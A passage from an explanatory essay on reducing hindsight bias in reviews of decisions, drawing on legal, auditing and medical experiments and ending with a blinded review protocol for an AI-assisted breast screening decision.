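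The supporting evidence is indirect. Gordon cites two studies in which people tried to recall their own predictions after learning the result. They showed less hindsight bias if they got back the notes they had made while predicting. But the notes may only have helped them remember, and someone reviewing another person's decision has made no prediction unless asked for one.

In auditing, supervisors who had approved an extra check in advance still marked the junior auditor down when the check found nothing. The ten British doctors who discussed a homicide case before learning the outcome did keep to their plans, though their account of the case changed. An earlier judgment therefore doesn't stop reviewers from changing their minds for a bad reason, but it does leave a record of the change. It can also make them unwilling to revise a written opinion when the result is good evidence against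 it.

### Written criteria

American judges often decide whether the police had "probable cause" for a search, either in advance, when the police ask for a warrant, or afterwards, when the police have searched without one. Gordon reports an experiment by Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich in which judges ruled much the same way whether or not they knew what the search had found, although knowing the result raised their estimates of how likely the search had been to find something. Rachlinski and his colleagues suspect that the judges relied on rules of thumb for common situations instead of on probabilities. Judges can develop those rules when they rule on warrants, because they don't yet know what the search will find.

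Criteria like these help only if reviewers can apply them without estimating how foreseeable the result was. The screening clinic's rule is precise, but it depends on an estimate of the woman's chance of cancer, which hindsight can inflate. The clinic would do better with rules about recorded facts, such as whether a second radiologist read every image above a certain score.

Most medical decisions can't be reviewed against written criteria. Gordon cites Hugh and Dekker's observation that comprehensive, up-to-date guidelines exist for only a small minority of conditions and rarely fit a patient exactly. The clinic also has to write its criteria before the case arises, since the jurors in Maksymov and Nelson's experiments partly fitted the standard of care to the verdict they had reached. Checking decisions against criteria also can't show whether the criteria are good, so a radiologist who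 follows a bad rule will pass every review.

### Considering other possible results

According to Gordon, listing other ways events could have turned out has reduced hindsight bias more consistently than any other mental exercise psychologists have tried. People have to write the list themselves, because asking them to keep other results in mind does nothing. A long list can backfire, probably because people who struggle to think of a tenth alternative conclude that the real result was bound to happen. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* notes that considering any alternative, not just the opposite result, can help, but finds little evidence that the technique improves clinical reasoning.

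*The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (Anderson, Jennings and colleagues, 1997) tested two remedies on 157 American state judges. The judges assessed an auditor who was being sued by a company that had bought one of his clients, over the client's poor prospects. Listing alternative results made no difference to their ratings. Judges who instead listed everyone who would have been harmed if the auditor had given the opposite opinion and been wrong rated him significantly more favorably than judges who had simply learned of the bad result. Their ratings were essentially the same as those of judges who had learned no result.

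This exercise draws reviewers' attention to the harm of calling back healthy women, which they have no reason to think about when looking at one woman with cancer. If the clinic called back 1,000 women with images and scores like those in the disputed case, it would find 5 cancers and send 995 healthy women for further tests.

It is a single experiment, though, and Anderson and colleagues did not ask the judges for probabilities, so it is unclear whether the judges found the failure harder to foresee or found it just as foreseeable and forgave the auditor anyway.

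Gordon also suggests adapting a procedure that Kahneman and Tversky devised for forecasts. The reviewer would look up how similar cases turned out before estimating how foreseeable this one was. The procedure suits assisted decisions unusually well, because the software's error rates already describe how similar cases turn out. The closest test is the brain-bleed mock trial, in which jurors who learned the AI's error rates were more lenient.

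### Separating fault from damages in court

A court can hide part of the result by splitting the trial, so that jurors hear how badly the plaintiff was hurt only after finding the defendant at fault. The severity of the injury should affect only the damages, but *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (Greene, 2021) describes an experiment in which mock jurors also used it to decide liability.

Matt Groebe, a doctoral student in psychology, describes two experiments he ran to test split trials in The Jury Expert. In the first, a town had not employed anyone to operate a bridge in winter, the river flooded, and the owner of a ruined bakery sued. Some students read the case as jurors, while others played town councillors before any flood and voted on whether to require an operator.

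| What the students knew | Share who voted for an operator or found the town liable |
|---|---|
| No flood had happened | 41% |
| A flood had destroyed the bakery, with no details of the damage | 54% |
| A flood had happened, with full details of the damage | 95% |

The 41-point difference between the two kinds of trial is much better evidence that hiding the details helps than the 13-point gap between the first two groups. Groebe concludes that splitting the trial essentially eliminated hindsight bias, because the 13-point gap was not significant. But that gap could still be real, and voting for a safety law is a different question from finding a town negligent. Oddly, the study's groups did not differ significantly in how probable they thought a preventable flood was, so the details seem to have made jurors harsher without making the flood look much more foreseeable.

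In the second experiment, everyone read the split trial. Groebe had some students read a story about a mild flood and then imagine the most likely damage to the bakery. The others read about a disastrous flood and imagined the most severe damage. In the first group, 52% ruled against the town, compared with 76% in the second. Jurors who don't know how bad the damage was imagine it, so a lawyer who gets them to picture a disaster can undo much of the benefit of splitting the trial. Hospital reviewers who hear only that there was an "adverse event" may also imagine how bad it was.

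Groebe notes that juries who find fault in a split trial also award higher damages than juries in ordinary trials. Brown and colleagues found a similar effect from two other reforms. One was an auditor judgment rule, which forbids jurors to second-guess judgments an auditor made in good faith and on a reasonable basis. The other was training in which jurors learned legal concepts and practiced applying them before they saw the case. Both reduced the blame jurors put on the audit firm, as did a note in the audit report about the disputed area. But among the few jurors who still found against the firm, those who had received the rule or the training wanted higher damages. If a reform cuts the chance of losing from 60% to 40% but raises the average award from $10 million to $15 million, the firm's expected damages are still $6 million.

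### Warnings and instructions

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers to ignore the result. A Central-Eastern European consensus statement on breast imaging, *Use of Diagnostic Imaging Modalities in Modern Screening, Diagnostics and Management*, recommends that experts in lawsuits simulate the real situation and use only the information available at the time. Fischhoff's students got much the same instruction and mostly failed to follow it. In Gordon's survey of later attempts, warnings, detailed explanations of the bias, payment for accuracy, accountability, feedback followed by another try, and group discussion all failed to reduce hindsight bias.

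*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) found that people who had first answered in hindsight gave lower probabilities when they were then instructed to answer in foresight, so part of the bias may come from how people understand the question.

Instructions may also reduce bias more in ratings of a decision than in estimates of probability. In *Debiasing the Outcome Effect*, Clarkson, Emby and Watt (2002) tested several instructions on people evaluating an auditor accused of negligence. A simple warning that the result could bias them had only a weak effect. Two stronger instructions reduced the outcome effect significantly. One stressed that judging a decision by its result is a mistake in reasoning. The other stressed how serious the evaluation was, which according to Gordon meant describing the professional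 and financial harm that an adverse verdict would do to the auditor.

The instruction about harm to the auditor may have worked by arousing sympathy. Gordon points out that in most personal injury cases the plaintiff's lawyer could make the same kind of appeal, and more effectively. A clinic would therefore do better to explain why it is a mistake to judge a decision by its result. Similarly, Diamond and Casper found in *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* that jurors in a price-fixing case followed instructions more readily when they heard the reasons for them. But agreeing with the reasons isn't enough. In the heart-surgery replication by Aiyer and colleagues, people who already thought that results shouldn't count still showed an outcome effect of 0.64 standard deviations.

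Explaining the circumstances of a decision can fail too, as it did when Brazel and colleagues included a note in the audit file attributing the budget overrun to justified skepticism. The supervisors could still see that the check had found nothing.

### Remedies that excuse too much

Most of these experiments count a remedy as a success if ratings after a bad result rise towards those of people who weren't told the result. A remedy that made everyone more lenient would pass that test, even if it made some judgments less accurate. Suppose a warning lowers every reviewer's estimate of the chance of negligence by 8 points. If reviewers' estimates follow the curve fitted to gambles for money, a reviewer who should say 8% would say 16%, and the warning would correct the error. A reviewer who should say 86% would say 66%, and the warning would increase the error by lowering the estimate to 58%.

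Grenier and colleagues found this pattern in most earlier remedies and used prospect theory to design a new intervention. It reduced both overreaction and underreaction if evaluators received it early in their judging. The evidence comes from one 2007 working paper, so the intervention needs independent testing before a court relies on it.

Some legal scholars would instead raise the standard of proof in negligence cases from "more likely than not" to "clear and convincing", usually taken to mean about 70% certainty. Gordon doubts that anyone knows the size of the bias well enough to set such a correction, and cites evidence that juries ignore the standard. If jurors did apply it, an auditor who was 86% likely to have been negligent would win the case, because the jurors would feel only 66% sure of the negligence.

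A better test of a remedy includes a careless decision as well as a careful one. Kadous's instruction to jurors about feelings did well on this test, because their ratings came to depend more on audit quality.

### A review protocol for an assisted decision

The screening clinic could combine several of these remedies, but it has to start before anything goes wrong. On the day of every decision, its system saves the image, the software's version and score, the radiologist's notes, the times she opened the image and signed the letter, and the software's error rates as the clinic then knew them. For the disputed all-clear, the file shows a low score and a figure of 5 cancers per 1,000 such images. If the clinic later learns that the true figure was 8, the file still shows 5, because that is the figure the radiologist had at the time. Nobody adds a summary written after the diagnosis or a new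 AI reading of the old image.

When the cancer is found, an administrator who takes no part in the review puts the file among 19 others from the same months, most of them from women who stayed healthy. Ten radiologists at another clinic read all 20 images with the scores, in the order the first radiologist saw them. For each image, they decide whether to call the woman back and mark anything suspicious. They then learn what the first radiologist decided and estimate the chance that she was careless.

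Suppose two of the ten would have called this woman back and marked the spot where the cancer later appeared, and the other eight would have sent the same all-clear. One of the reviewers puts the chance of carelessness at 15%.

The clinic then tells the reviewers about the cancer, and they estimate again. The same reviewer now says 40%, and the clinic asks him what new evidence justifies the change. The missed cancer justifies part of it. In the earlier example, a miss was about 1.7 times as probable if the radiologist had merely accepted the software's score, which raises his first estimate from 15% to about 23%. He needs other evidence for the remaining 17 points. Evidence that she was answering messages while the image was open would count, but the tumour's position would not, because she could not have known it. If a pathologist finds that the tumour had grown slowly, that is evidence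 that it left a trace on the image, but the ten blinded readings have already measured how visible the trace was. If the reviewer has nothing to add, the clinic records 23% and keeps both of his estimates on file.

The evidence for the steps is uneven.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Save what the person and the software showed | Inferred from evidence that later summaries reveal the result |
| Include the software's error rates | Tested on mock jurors, not on professional reviewers |
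| Read the image blind among others | Tested with radiologists, but without AI scores |
| Hide the radiologist's decision at first | A legal scholars' proposal, apparently untested |
| Estimate before and after learning the result | Indirect evidence, some of it discouraging |
| Ask for a new fact | Inferred from Bayes' rule |

The last step is the most likely to fall short. The Dutch supervisors wrote sensible comments on their trainees even when a bad result had lowered the grade, so a reviewer may well find a respectable reason for a change that hindsight caused. Listing the acceptable reasons in advance would make that harder. The whole procedure also takes a lot of work, with 200 readings for one disputed case. Three reviewers reading ten files each would need only 30, but three reviewers can't show whether a fifth or a half of all radiologists would have called the woman back.

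Reviewers can't always be blinded to the outcome. In a small clinic, everyone may know about the case. A hospital record can reveal the harm, as it did for the woman with the perforated ulcer, whom staff had to rub awake. In a driving accident, the conduct under review may continue until the moment of impact. In these cases, reviewers can instead use criteria written in advance and list who the opposite decision would have harmed.

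Often, though, investigators can blind part of the review. In the Tempe case, they could have cut the last minute from the recording of the operator, mixed the rest with recordings of colleagues on uneventful drives, and asked supervisors elsewhere to rate how well each operator was watching the road.
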